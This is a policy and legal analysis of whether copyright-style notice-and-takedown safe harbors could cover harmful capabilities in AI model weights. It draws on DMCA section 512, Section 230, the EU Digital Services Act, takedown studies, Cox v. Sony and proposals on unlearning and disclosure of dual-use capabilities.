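# Notice-and-takedown safe harbors for harmful capabilities in AI model weights

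## How a notice-and-takedown safe harbor works

A safe harbor is a legal rule that shields a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. Since 1998, websites that store other people's files and search engines that link to them have had a safe harbor from copyright claims in the United States. The main condition is that they promptly remove material once the copyright owner tells them about it, a procedure called notice-and-takedown.

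Suppose a company releases an AI model, and a month later an outside biologist shows that the model gives real help to someone trying to grow a dangerous pathogen. Should the law protect the company from lawsuits over that help if it removes the ability soon after the biologist reports it? Would such protection make models safer, or would companies test less before release because they could fix problems later?

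The ability in this example is a harmful capability, meaning something a model can do that seriously helps someone cause harm. The company is the model's developer, the organisation that trained it or released a modified version of it. Copyright law is the obvious template for protecting developers, but several parts of its procedure depend on facts about files that are not true of models.

### The copyright procedure

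Congress created the notice-and-takedown procedure in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), and it is now in section 512 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code. Subsection (c) covers hosts, the services that store and distribute files uploaded by others. Without the safe harbor, a studio could sue a video site for its part in the infringement when a user uploads the studio's film without permission. The liability a host would face without the safe harbor is its background liability.

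To qualify, the site must be storing the film "at the direction of a user". It must not know that the film infringes, or be aware of facts that make the infringement apparent, and if it finds out, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the film or block access. If it has the right and ability to control the infringing activity, it must not earn money directly from that activity. It must also name an agent to receive notices. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's public guide, *Section 512 of Title 17*, the agent's registration lapses after three years unless the site renews it. The site does not have to search its own servers for infringement. A site that meets these conditions owes no damages, although a court can still order it to block specific material or close an account.

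The notice must be in writing, with the signature and contact details of the copyright owner or someone acting for the owner. It must identify the original work and the infringing material, and give the host enough information to find that material, which in practice often means a specific web address. The sender must also state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and affirm that the notice is accurate, but only the claim of authority to act for the owner is made under penalty of perjury. A valid notice therefore does not have to include proof of infringement, and the host can act on it without weighing evidence.

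A notice that lacks these elements does not count as giving the host knowledge. But if the notice still identifies the work, the material and the sender, the host must try to get the missing parts before treating it as void.

The location is probably the most important of these elements, because it lets a clerk handle a legal complaint in a few minutes by going to the address and disabling the file.

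The statute sets no fixed deadline for removal, but the U.S. Copyright Office expects larger services to move faster than smaller ones. After removing the material, the host must promptly tell the uploader. The host has to remove only the material that the notice identified, so if a second user uploads the same film, the studio has to send another notice. Section 512 does not require hosts to stop removed material from reappearing, a duty lawyers call stay-down.

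The uploader can reply with a counter-notice. She identifies the film and where it was posted, declares under penalty of perjury that she believes the removal was a mistake or a misidentification, and accepts the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host forwards the counter-notice to the studio and restores the film 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the studio reports that it has sued. A host that follows these steps is protected from the uploader's claims over the removal and the studio's claims over the film, and it doesn't have to decide who is right.

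A disputed file goes back online unless someone goes to court. This default is tolerable for a film, because the studio can still win damages later, but it would be strange for a model that helps people grow pathogens.

Two further rules deal with people who abuse the system. First, a host must adopt and reasonably implement a policy of closing the accounts of "repeat infringers" in appropriate circumstances. The statute sets no number of notices that makes someone a repeat infringer, and the Copyright Office reads the term to include users who have repeatedly had material taken down, even if no court found that they infringed. Second, anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes is liable for the resulting damages and legal fees, and the same rule covers false counter-notices. Because the misrepresentation must be knowing, a sender who makes an honest mistake owes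 nothing under this rule.

Subsection (d) gives search engines and other linking services nearly the same protection as hosts. The conditions on knowledge and financial benefit are the same, but the notice identifies a link, which the search engine removes. The file stays online, and anyone who has its address can still download it. Only hosts have a duty to restore material after a counter-notice, so the statute gives a site no equivalent way to get back into search results.

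### Two other designs

Section 230, the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, dates from 1996 and is much simpler. No online service may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. It has no notice procedure or removal deadline, so a service that leaves a defamatory post up after ten complaints keeps its immunity. A separate clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The immunity does not extend to federal criminal law or to intellectual property, which is why copyright has its own procedure. In 2018, Congress added an exception for certain sex-trafficking claims.

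An early Section 230 case tested whether an online service becomes liable for a user's post once it has been notified of it. An anonymous America Online user posted hoax advertisements that tied a man named Kenneth Zeran to offensive merchandise about the Oklahoma City bombing, and Zeran sued the company for failing to remove them promptly. The Daily Journal's *Major court cases over the past 30 years involving Section 230* recounts that the federal appeals court ruled against him, reasoning that liability after notice would still treat the company as a publisher, chill speech and discourage services from policing themselves. The concern about speech applies to notice-and-takedown in general, because a host that risks a lawsuit by keeping a post and risks nothing by deleting it will tend to delete it.

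Section 230 may not last in its present form. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on changing it in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court*, 2026). The same year, a resolution before the California State Assembly urged Congress to adopt a pending bill that would end Section 230 over two years.

The European Union's rule falls between the two American ones. It began as Article 14 of the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, under which a host is not liable for what users store as long as it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or information (Barata, *Directive 2000/31/EC on Certain Legal Aspects of Information Society Services*). The Digital Services Act keeps this rule in Article 6, which exempts a host if it does not know of the illegal content, or if it acts expeditiously once it does (Council of the European Union, 2022).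 For damages claims, a host counts as knowing if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. The rule covers every kind of illegal content, from pirated films to counterfeit goods.

Under Article 16, any person or organisation may send a notice, whereas only the owner or the owner's agent can send one under section 512. The sender explains why the content is illegal, gives its exact electronic location, and states a good-faith belief that the notice is accurate and complete. Such a notice gives the host knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". The American procedure depends instead on the form of the notice. A European host that receives a well-formed but debatable complaint does not automatically lose its exemption by leaving the content up.

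The host must also give the uploader reasons for a removal, and online platforms above a certain size must offer an internal appeal. Keller and Barata note in *Digital Services Act (DSA)* that the Act sets no deadline for responding to notices. They add that platforms must act against people who repeatedly file abusive notices and users who repeatedly break the rules. Like section 512, the Act imposes no general duty to monitor.

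### A defence, for somebody else's material

These safe harbors are defences that a company can raise after being sued, and they do not themselves create liability. The Copyright Office describes responding to a copyright notice as "always voluntary". A host that ignores one loses the defence but does not break the law by doing so. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) states that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses from liability". The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) likewise explains that service providers need not follow the DMCA's conditions and are not necessarily liable if they do not. The European exemption works the same way, but the Digital Services Act separately requires hosts to run a notice system, and regulators can fine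 those that do not.

In the pathogen case, the developer gains from a safe harbor only to the extent that a court might otherwise hold it liable for what a stranger did with its model. If that risk is small, the developer has little reason to accept conditions in exchange for protection. The copyright and EU rules also depend on some other law that makes the material unlawful. A regime for models would need a similar rule defining how much help with which harms is unlawful.

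A second problem with the analogy is that all three rules protect a company from liability for material that someone else supplied. The exemption in the Council of the European Union's text does not cover information that the provider itself supplied. Section 230 likewise does not protect services from responsibility for "information that they have developed", according to the Congressional Research Service's overview, *Section 230*. The overview also reports that lawsuits over the design of an online service, rather than its users' posts, have had mixed results.

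In the pathogen case the developer made the model, so in copyright terms the developer looks more like the woman who uploaded the film than like the video site. A service such as Hugging Face, which stores models that other people upload, looks like a host, and extending a host's protection to it would be a fairly modest step. Protecting the developer would be a larger step, because it would cover a company's own product if the company repairs it after a complaint. A host can plausibly claim that it never looked at the file, but a developer chose the training data and decided which tests to run before release. The case for protecting the developer therefore has to rest on something else, perhaps how hard it is to predict what a model can do.

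### Why a capability has no address

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as numbers, combines them with stored numbers called weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model behaves. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary portable drive.

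A developer's options after a complaint depend on who holds that file. A hosted model runs only on servers that the developer or a contractor controls. Users send text and get text back but never hold the weights. The developer can filter requests, replace the model overnight for every user, or switch it off. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run them and retrain them. Once the biologist in the example has a copy on her own machine, the developer cannot update it, filter what goes into it or delete it. The same is true of every other copy downloaded during that first month.

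Even a developer that still controls every copy of a model has trouble finding what it needs to remove. Training begins with random weights. A program gives the model a passage, measures how badly the model predicted the next fragment, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each step replaces a weight *w* with *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and *η* is a small step size. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. A virology paper in that text makes small changes to a great many weights, which chemistry textbooks and cookery blogs also change, so the paper is not stored as a document at some position in the file.

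When a model helps someone grow a virus, it uses many of the same weights that it uses to explain vaccines to a student. Researchers can sometimes find parts of a network that matter more for one subject than for another, but no index links "help with this pathogen" to a range of bytes that an engineer could delete. Some of the capability may not come from dangerous text, since a model can combine facts that are harmless on their own.

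A notice about a model could therefore identify either the whole weights file, by its web address, or a behaviour, by listing prompts and the answers they produce. Removing the file takes away everything else the model does, including the vaccine lessons. To act on a notice about a behaviour, the developer has to alter the model or its surroundings. It might apply a patch, which is a change to a hosted model or the filters around it that stops the reported behaviour. It might also try unlearning, which changes the weights so that the model loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Someone then has to test whether the fix worked, whereas for a film it is enough to click the old link and see whether it still plays.

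The table matches each part of the copyright procedure with the nearest equivalent for a model.

| Part of the procedure | Copyright | Would-be counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Material | An infringing file, such as a film | A harmful capability, such as help with growing a pathogen |
| Location | A web address | The address of the entire weights file, or a set of prompts that bring out the behaviour; the capability itself has no address |
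| Notifier | The copyright owner or the owner's agent | Unclear, since nobody owns the harm; possibly outside researchers, a government testing body or a victim |
| Removal | The host disables the file, or the search engine drops the link | A host delists the weights, or the developer patches the hosted model, withdraws it, or applies unlearning |
| Counter-notice | The uploader swears that the removal was a mistake, and the file returns in 10 to 14 business days | The developer disputes that the capability is real or serious; automatic restoration could put a dangerous model back online |
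| Repeat offender | An account holder whose uploads keep drawing valid notices | A developer whose releases keep turning out to have harmful capabilities, or an account that keeps re-uploading delisted weights |

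## What safe harbors did to hosting and search

Websites and search engines have operated under section 512 since 1998, long enough for researchers to measure some of its effects. Most of the evidence concerns copyright. A smaller, newer set of studies covers sexual images posted without the subject's consent, which federal law did not require American hosts to remove until 2026.

### Speed

The clearest evidence that liability makes a host act quickly comes from an audit of X, formerly Twitter. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to make nude pictures of five women who do not exist. They used facial recognition and reverse image searches to make sure none of the pictures resembled a real person. Then they posted 50 copies from ten new accounts and asked X to remove every one. For 25 copies they used X's copyright form, and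 for the other 25 its form for non-consensual nudity, which X's rules prohibit. They worded the two complaints as similarly as they could, but the copyright complaint had to be longer because X had asked for more information when they tried a brief one.

X removed all 25 images reported as copyright violations within 25 hours, after an average of 20.3 hours. It removed none of the 25 images reported under its nudity policy during the three weeks that the researchers monitored them. X also temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted the images reported for copyright. The five accounts that had posted the other images received no notice, although X's policy called for immediate and permanent suspension.

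The test covered only 50 posts on one platform, which drew about eight views each, and X might treat a widely shared picture of a real person differently. Still, a split of 25 to 0 is too large to put down to chance, and both groups used the same pictures. The two kinds of report carried different legal risks, because X could lose its safe harbor if it ignored a copyright notice, while Section 230 protected it if it ignored a report of non-consensual nudity. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Li as saying that legal pressure works and platform goodwill doesn't.

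The women who claimed copyright were fictional and had randomly generated street addresses. X took the pictures down anyway, so it probably checked little beyond whether the form was complete.

The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives victims of this abuse their own removal procedure. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms that carry users' posts to remove such images on request. The person shown can send the request without owning any copyright. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal duty on May 19, 2026. According to the FTC (2026), platforms must remove the image and any identical copies they know of within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

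A host that doesn't need section 512's protection can ignore a copyright notice. The Take It Down Act makes it illegal for a platform to ignore a valid removal request, so platforms have a reason to comply even when a court probably wouldn't hold them liable for the image itself.

It is too early to tell how well platforms comply. The week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including X, to remind them of the duty. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged platforms to include the new removals in their published statistics. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still asking the public for complaints about platforms that had missed the 48-hour limit.

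The FTC also wrote to 12 "nudify" websites, whose software turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude (JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026)). These sites are closer to an AI developer than X is, since they run the tool that makes the picture. But the FTC objected that the sites gave people no way to request the removal of images on them. It added that the letters were not a formal finding of violation. The removal duty covers pictures on a site and does not require the site to remove its software's ability to make more.

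### Errors

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) is the most detailed study of whether copyright notices are accurate. It started with the more than 108 million removal requests that Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices, received between May and October 2013. Each request asks for the removal of one item, and one notice can contain many requests. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,826 requests, and a team that included law students compared the work named in each with the material it targeted.

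In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the targeted material plainly did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which would come to about 4.5 million requests over the whole six months. The team marked 28.4% as questionable, meaning that something on the face of the request called for human review. The most common problem, at 15.4%, was doubtful compliance with the statute's requirements, such as a failure to identify the work properly. Another 7.3% raised a possible fair use defence, which in American law permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism. Some senders were still reporting links to Megaupload, a file-sharing site, two years after it shut down.

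A questionable request may still be valid, so 28.4% is not an error rate. But hardly anyone checked these requests. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"* reports that Google acted on 97.5% of the requests it received. If that rate held for the sample, Google acted on at least nine in ten of the questionable requests, even if every request it refused was questionable.

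Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* criticizes the study because the notices it examined went overwhelmingly to Google, which also paid for part of the research. Urban and colleagues state that Google had no say in the design or the results, but the objection about the sample is fair. Google's web search received 99.8% of the requests in the archive, and automated systems apparently generated all the requests in the sample. The figures are therefore weak evidence about a mid-sized host that gets a few notices a week and has someone read them, which Urban and colleagues found was still the usual practice among the companies they interviewed.

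Notices written by people were no better. In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, where individuals and small businesses sent most of the complaints, 70% raised serious questions. One person sent 53% of that sample, and all of her requests were probably invalid. Without her requests, the share falls to a little over a third, still higher than for automated notices.

Researchers have paid less attention to the opposite mistake, in which a host leaves up something it should have removed. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021), which keeps a list of studies on wrongful removal, points out that academics and advocates particularly interested in free expression wrote many of them. Rights holders and victims of defamation have produced less data.

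The American procedure relies on the counter-notice to correct errors, but almost nobody sends one. Urban and colleagues surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of notices. Only one of them received more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and many received none, including some services that handled thousands of notices. One sender received seven in two years, while sending Google nearly 9,000 notices.

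The services gave several reasons for this. The typical recipient of a notice knows little about copyright and finds the letter frightening. To answer it, she must give her name and address to the company accusing her and accept that it may sue. Some large services now remove material within minutes, but she has to wait at least ten business days to get hers back. In October 2008, YouTube removed several of John McCain's campaign advertisements, when a ten-business-day wait would have used up much of the time left before the presidential election.

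These deterrents work poorly on people outside the reach of American courts. Of the seven counter-notices just mentioned, five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites that knew the sender would not sue them there. Another company described a Ukrainian uploader who claimed worldwide distribution rights to a newly released film, so the company had to sue in Ukraine or let the film go back up. The counter-notice therefore seems to have discouraged honest users more than determined pirates.

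Other people send false notices on purpose. In 2026 the trade magazine Press Gazette published an investigation of Clickout Media, a company that buys news sites and fills them with gambling links. Within days Google had removed the article from its results after an anonymous complaint, and it removed another publication's follow-up after a second complaint. According to Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story*, the complaint against Press Gazette accused it of copying an unrelated article in The Verge word for word. Nobody has established who sent it. Google had restored the investigation by March 31, but by then readers had probably lost much of their interest.

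The penalty for knowing misrepresentation does little to deter such senders. EFF's *What Proponents of Digital Replica Laws Can Learn* (2025) explains that some courts excuse even an absurd claim if the sender sincerely believed it. EFF is a digital rights group that campaigns against laws of this kind, but people interviewed by Urban and colleagues also described the penalty as weak.

The federal appeals court in *Zeran v. America Online* predicted this pattern in 1997. It reasoned that a service that became liable once notified would have to investigate every complaint quickly and make a legal judgment about each one. Only leaving a post up could cost the service money, so anyone who disliked a lawful post could get it deleted for free.

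Copyright law has this imbalance. According to the Congressional Research Service, a court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A host that removes a lawful file in good faith, however, normally owes nothing. The Zeran court avoided the problem by reading Section 230 to give hosts immunity even after notice. This protected lawful posts from being removed over careless complaints, but it also left X free to ignore all 25 of the nudity reports.

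### Persistence

Removing one copy of an image does not remove the others. Before their main experiment, Li and colleagues posted the same image twice on X and reported one copy. X removed only that copy, even when the same account had posted both. A victim has to find and report every copy, and start again when the image appears on another site.

The number of notices gives some idea of the work involved. The copyright research centre CREATe cites an early study that found only 734 notices to Google from March 2002 to August 2005. By 2013 Google was receiving more than 100 million requests in half a year. The web grew enormously in that time and senders switched to automated tools, so re-uploading explains only part of the increase.

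A host can reduce the burden by recognising material it has seen before. The simplest method uses a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Identical files have the same hash, so a host can keep a list of hashes of removed files and block any upload that matches. But changing a single pixel of an image completely changes its ordinary hash. A perceptual hash is computed from what the image looks like, so it changes little after small edits such as resizing. Li and colleagues note that people can still evade it by editing the image.

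YouTube's Content ID applies the same idea to sound and video. A film studio supplies a reference copy, software reduces it to a numerical summary called a fingerprint, and YouTube compares new uploads with its stored fingerprints. When it finds a match, the studio can have the video blocked or take the advertising revenue. For a film, this comes close to stay-down. Hosts use a similar system, PhotoDNA, to stop known images of child sexual abuse at upload.

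All these systems need a reference copy and can detect only resemblance to it. The Kluwer Copyright Blog (2018) observes that automation makes sense for an unambiguous pirated copy but causes problems when someone has to judge whether the complaint is valid. A parody and a pirated clip may contain the same thirty seconds of film. Filtering is also expensive. Smaller services told Urban and colleagues that they could not afford it and feared it would become expected of them, through court rulings or custom.

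When a whole site disappears, its users may go elsewhere. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down in May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, collected 48 weeks of posts from three other sites that host such material. For each site, they estimated how many deepfakes users would have posted without these events, using a weighted average of the site's other pornography categories that had tracked the deepfake section before the shutdown. On all three sites, the actual number of posts or requests rose above the estimate and stayed there for a prolonged period.

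The authors conclude that the two events moved the activity without reducing it. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. On one site the increase began before either event. AI image tools were also improving throughout 2025, which would raise the number of deepfakes relative to other pornography with or without a new law. The duty to remove images would not take effect for another year, so the study tested the loss of a popular site and the threat of a law, not takedown itself. The authors found no sign that any of the three sites was taking material down.

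Search engines can make material harder to find even while it stays online. Google removes individual links, and since August 2012 it has also lowered the ranking of sites that attract many valid copyright notices (Google's *An update to our search algorithms* (2012)). The lower ranking applies to the whole site, including pages that nobody has reported. In May 2016, Google found that these sites lost an average of 89% of their visitors from Google Search (TorrentFreak's *Punishing pirate sites in search results works* (2016)).

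But Google supplied only about 8% of traffic to sites offering pirated material, according to a technology trade group's estimate reported in Fortune's *Google sends little traffic to pirate sites* (2013). A typical site that lost 89% of that traffic would lose about 7% of its visitors. This estimate is rough because the two numbers come from different years and from interested parties, but most users of such sites evidently knew where to go without Google.

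TorrentFreak's *Google Downranks 65,000 Pirate Sites in Search Results* reports that many sites also changed web addresses to escape the penalty, while smaller and less reputable sites picked up some of the lost search traffic. Google later told the U.S. Copyright Office that it had started catching sites that redirected visitors to a new address (Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Strengthens The Pirate (DMCA) Penalty Algorithm* (2022)). It has refused to remove entire sites from its results, saying this would also hide lawful pages.

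### Investment and neglect

Supporters of safe harbors credit them with much of the modern internet. One company told Urban and colleagues that section 512 was the "foundational legal enabler of online services", and others considered it essential to their survival. According to an article written from Google's side and published by the American Bar Association, the law gave online companies the legal certainty they needed to grow. EFF argues that without it Hollywood could have vetoed any new service that might carry copyrighted work.

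The evidence that safe harbors encouraged investment is mostly testimony from companies that benefit from the law and groups that support it, and none of it compares investment with and without a safe harbor. The claim is still plausible because copyright damages can be so large. A young video site found liable for 10,000 infringing clips, each a separate work, would owe $7.5 million at the statutory minimum and could owe $1.5 billion at the maximum. Few investors would accept that risk for a business whose users choose what to upload. Where potential damages are small or unlikely, a safe harbor should do much less to encourage investment.

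The opposing argument is that the law rewarded companies for not checking what users uploaded. If a host has people review uploads, they may find infringing files, which the host must then remove or risk losing the safe harbor. Without that review, it has nothing to act on until it receives a notice.

The behaviour of large services does not fit this argument well. YouTube built Content ID and Google changed its rankings, though section 512 required neither. Urban and colleagues found other services that filtered uploads or let trusted copyright owners remove files directly. These companies probably did not act out of goodwill alone, because they were receiving enormous numbers of notices and powerful industries were pressing them to do more. Services that attracted few complaints mostly did only what the statute required.

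Neglect is easier to find where companies faced no penalty for ignoring complaints. X left up pictures that broke its own rules even after people reported them. One internet access provider told Urban and colleagues that it received around 12 million notices a year about its customers' file sharing and deleted them, since section 512 does not require a company that only carries data to act on such notices. Such a company must still close the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and a dispute over that condition reached the Supreme Court.

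### Cox v. Sony

Music companies sent the internet provider Cox Communications notices identifying customers who were using file-sharing software to download songs illegally. In 2018 they sued Cox for continuing to serve customers they had reported repeatedly. Cox had closed the accounts of 32 repeat infringers, according to Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin*. An earlier ruling had denied Cox the safe harbor because it lacked a reasonable policy for closing such accounts. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

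The award depended on contributory infringement, a doctrine that makes one party responsible for helping another to infringe. Lower courts had generally held a company liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. The appeals court upheld the verdict under that test, reasoning that Cox had kept supplying connections to people it knew would use them to infringe.

On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the verdict. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that contributory infringement requires intent and that a plaintiff can prove intent in only two ways. Either the company induced the infringement, for example by promoting its service to pirates, or it provided a service tailored to infringement. Cox had done neither. An internet connection has many lawful uses, and knowing that some customers will misuse it is not enough to prove intent.

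Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win because it had not intended to help anyone infringe. But she thought the majority had gone much further than the case required by ruling out other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting. She also objected to the ruling's effect on the safe harbor, through which Congress had offered providers protection from liability if they acted against infringement. If providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability", she wrote, they have little reason to do so.

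The music companies had similarly argued that the safe harbor would have no effect if providers were free to keep serving known infringers. The majority answered that the safe harbor only creates defences, so its existence cannot show that Congress meant providers to be liable. The majority added that Congress usually says so expressly when it wants one party to answer for another's wrongdoing, and the Court was reluctant to extend that liability on its own.

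This answer is a reasonable reading of the statute, but it does not address Sotomayor's prediction about how companies will behave once the threat is gone. The results of the X audit suggest she may be right. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could respond by rewriting the standard for liability or by making some of the safe harbor's conditions mandatory. The Take It Down Act already takes the mandatory approach to intimate images.

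Lawyers disagree about how much liability is left. The Nova Southeastern article treats the safe harbor as finished. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* (2026) think copyright owners now have a harder case to make, but that platforms which ignore piracy are not immune. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, accuse the majority of misdescribing its own precedents and expect plenty of litigation over what it meant. A host can still be liable for infringing directly, or for profiting directly from infringement it had the power to stop. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to sue AI companies when users infringe copyright with the companies' tools. The ruling does not settle whether a developer is liable for other harms, such as help with a pathogen.

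### When takedown worked

Takedown worked best when ignoring a notice was likely to leave the recipient worse off than obeying it. That risk has to come from a law other than the safe harbor. X faced such a risk when it received notices through its copyright form, but Cox turned out not to face one when it ignored the notices it received.

The notice also had to identify a particular item that a clerk or a program could recognise. When a complaint required judgment, as with fair use, services mostly complied without assessing it. Preventing removed material from being uploaded again was even harder, because the host needed a reference copy and could only detect new uploads that resembled it.

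A takedown notice worked only if its recipient controlled the copy that people were using. A host could delete the only copy of a film on its servers. Google could remove a search link to a pirate site, but most of the site's visitors never used that link. When MrDeepfakes closed, deepfake users could go to other sites.

Finally, society had to be able to accept many mistaken removals. Google appears to have granted most of the questionable requests about its web search, and almost no uploaders asked hosts to restore their files, although they could. Much of what was removed by mistake therefore probably stayed down. People usually lost a search result or a video, which may be tolerable when the alternative is a lawsuit over every upload.

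## What a notice would have to show, and how a fix would be checked

A harmful capability has no URL or other address for a notice to cite, so the notice would have to rely on a test of what the model can do. Checking the developer's fix would require the same kind of test. If the test is poor, a developer could lose its safe-harbor protection over a capability the model barely has, or keep that protection after a fix that did nothing.

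In July 2023, about forty lawyers and computer scientists met to discuss generative AI, including whether notice-and-takedown could work for a trained model. In *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) warn against equating notice-and-takedown with unlearning. Training spreads the effects of each example throughout the weights, so an engineer who wants to remove one has to find and cancel all of its effects or retrain the whole model without it. Retraining could already cost millions of dollars in 2023.

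They also point out that researchers have not agreed on how to define an example's influence on a model, or on how much of that influence must go before the example counts as removed. Two teams can therefore test the same model and disagree about whether the removal worked.

The workshop dealt mainly with copyright and privacy, where the thing to remove is a novel or somebody's phone number. A capability is easier to deal with in one respect. A novelist may care whether any trace of her book remains in the weights, but a biologist who reports a pathogen risk only cares what the model can help people do. The developer therefore doesn't need to know which virology papers the capability came from, as long as somebody can measure whether the model still gives that help by any route.

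Cooper and colleagues caution that such measurements go out of date as methods for extracting data improve, so a model that passed last year's test may fail this year's. They also suggest that removed data might "resurface" when someone retrains the model on similar material. They called this speculation, but later experiments on unlearning have found the same thing.

### Blocking one false sentence

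The law professor Eugene Volokh worked out a version of notice-and-takedown for AI output in a 2023 post on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, titled *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. His example is a man he calls R.R., whom a chatbot had falsely linked to a federal crime, using invented quotations as support.

Under the proposal, R.R. tells the company that the story is false. An employee searches news databases, finds no such quotations and no record of a prosecution, and adds the allegation to a table of things the chatbot must not output. A filter then checks each answer against the table before the user sees it, and the model's weights don't change. If the company does nothing after the notice, it is spreading a statement it knows is false, or at least has good reason to doubt. Volokh argues that this would satisfy the "actual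 malice" standard, the hardest test an American defamation plaintiff can face. Lawyers have begun to advise companies along these lines. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* recommends a rapid process for correcting false output, because courts will probably treat inaction after a notice as evidence of recklessness.

Volokh concedes that the filter would block some harmless sentences about R.R. and miss some reworded versions of the lie. He thinks the law should require only reasonable steps, and that a company that thinks even those are impossible should have to prove it. He would not make the company investigate when the facts are in real dispute, for instance because a credible newspaper made the allegation.

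This seems workable for libel, but most of the reasons why don't apply to a harmful capability. R.R.'s notice contains the name and the allegation, which are all the company has to block. A model could help someone grow a pathogen through countless different answers, many of which a vaccine researcher also needs. An employee with a search engine can establish that a quotation is fake, but judging whether a laboratory protocol would work takes an expert and perhaps a laboratory.

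People who try to get around the filter also matter much more with a pathogen than in R.R.'s case. Volokh can largely ignore them because the damage to R.R. comes from people who innocently look him up, and anyone who tricks the chatbot into repeating the story probably won't believe it. With a pathogen, the person who works hardest to get around the filter is the one the law is meant to stop. A filter also does nothing about copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

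### The contents of a valid notice

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) is the most developed proposal for reporting dangerous capabilities. "Dual-use" capabilities are those that can serve both attack and defence. People who discover one would report it to a central office, which would pass serious reports to the agencies and companies that can respond. The scheme would give early warning and would not decide liability, but it shows what a useful report has to contain.

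A notice would first have to identify the exact model. O'Brien and colleagues ask for a standardised model identifier. This is easy for an open-weight model, since a hash of the weights file identifies a single version. A hosted model is harder to identify because its developer can change it without changing its name. The filters and tools around it also affect what users can get from it. The developer would have to keep the reported version available to testers, or it could answer any notice by saying that the model had since changed.

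The notice would next have to describe what the model helped someone do and how the tester scored the answers. A second laboratory should be able to run the same test from that description and get roughly the same result. A single alarming answer wouldn't be enough, since it may be a fluke or may be wrong.

The notice would then need evidence that the model adds something to what people can already find in libraries and search engines. The direct way to measure this is to give two similar groups a harmless stand-in task and let only one group use the model. Suppose 12 of 40 people succeed with the model and 10 of 40 succeed without it. The model seems to add 5 percentage points to the success rate, but with groups this small, chance could easily produce a gap of 10 points. To detect a true rise from 25% to 30% four times out of five, at the usual level of significance, a tester would need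 about 1,250 people in each group.

Hardly any outside researcher could afford that, and the capability would remain available while the trial ran. A law could deal with this by accepting notices in two stages. A preliminary notice, based on expert grading of the model's answers, would oblige the developer to investigate and perhaps to restrict the model temporarily. The developer would risk losing its safe harbor only after stronger evidence arrived. Section 512's rule that a host must follow up on some incomplete notices is a modest precedent for this.

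Finally, the law needs a severity threshold. O'Brien and colleagues take theirs from a 2023 executive order, since revoked, which covered models that pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical or biological weapons. Many of the experts they interviewed volunteered that such definitions are too vague. A vague threshold can lead companies to report everything to avoid liability, or too little if they aren't sure the legal protections cover a given report.

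A vague threshold would do more damage in a safe harbor, where it determines when the developer's duty begins. "Substantially" could mean that a novice's chance of success rises from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 50%. A regulator would probably have to publish a threshold and a test for each kind of harm before anyone sent a notice. Developers would then know what to test for before release, but the list would not cover capabilities that nobody had thought of.

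### Who could send one

The European rule lets anyone notify a host, and there is a case for doing the same here, because nobody can predict who will find a dangerous capability. But each notice would be expensive to assess. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their central office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or roughly $8,000 to $80,000 per report. A system for capabilities would break down at a tiny fraction of the volume of copyright requests Google receives.

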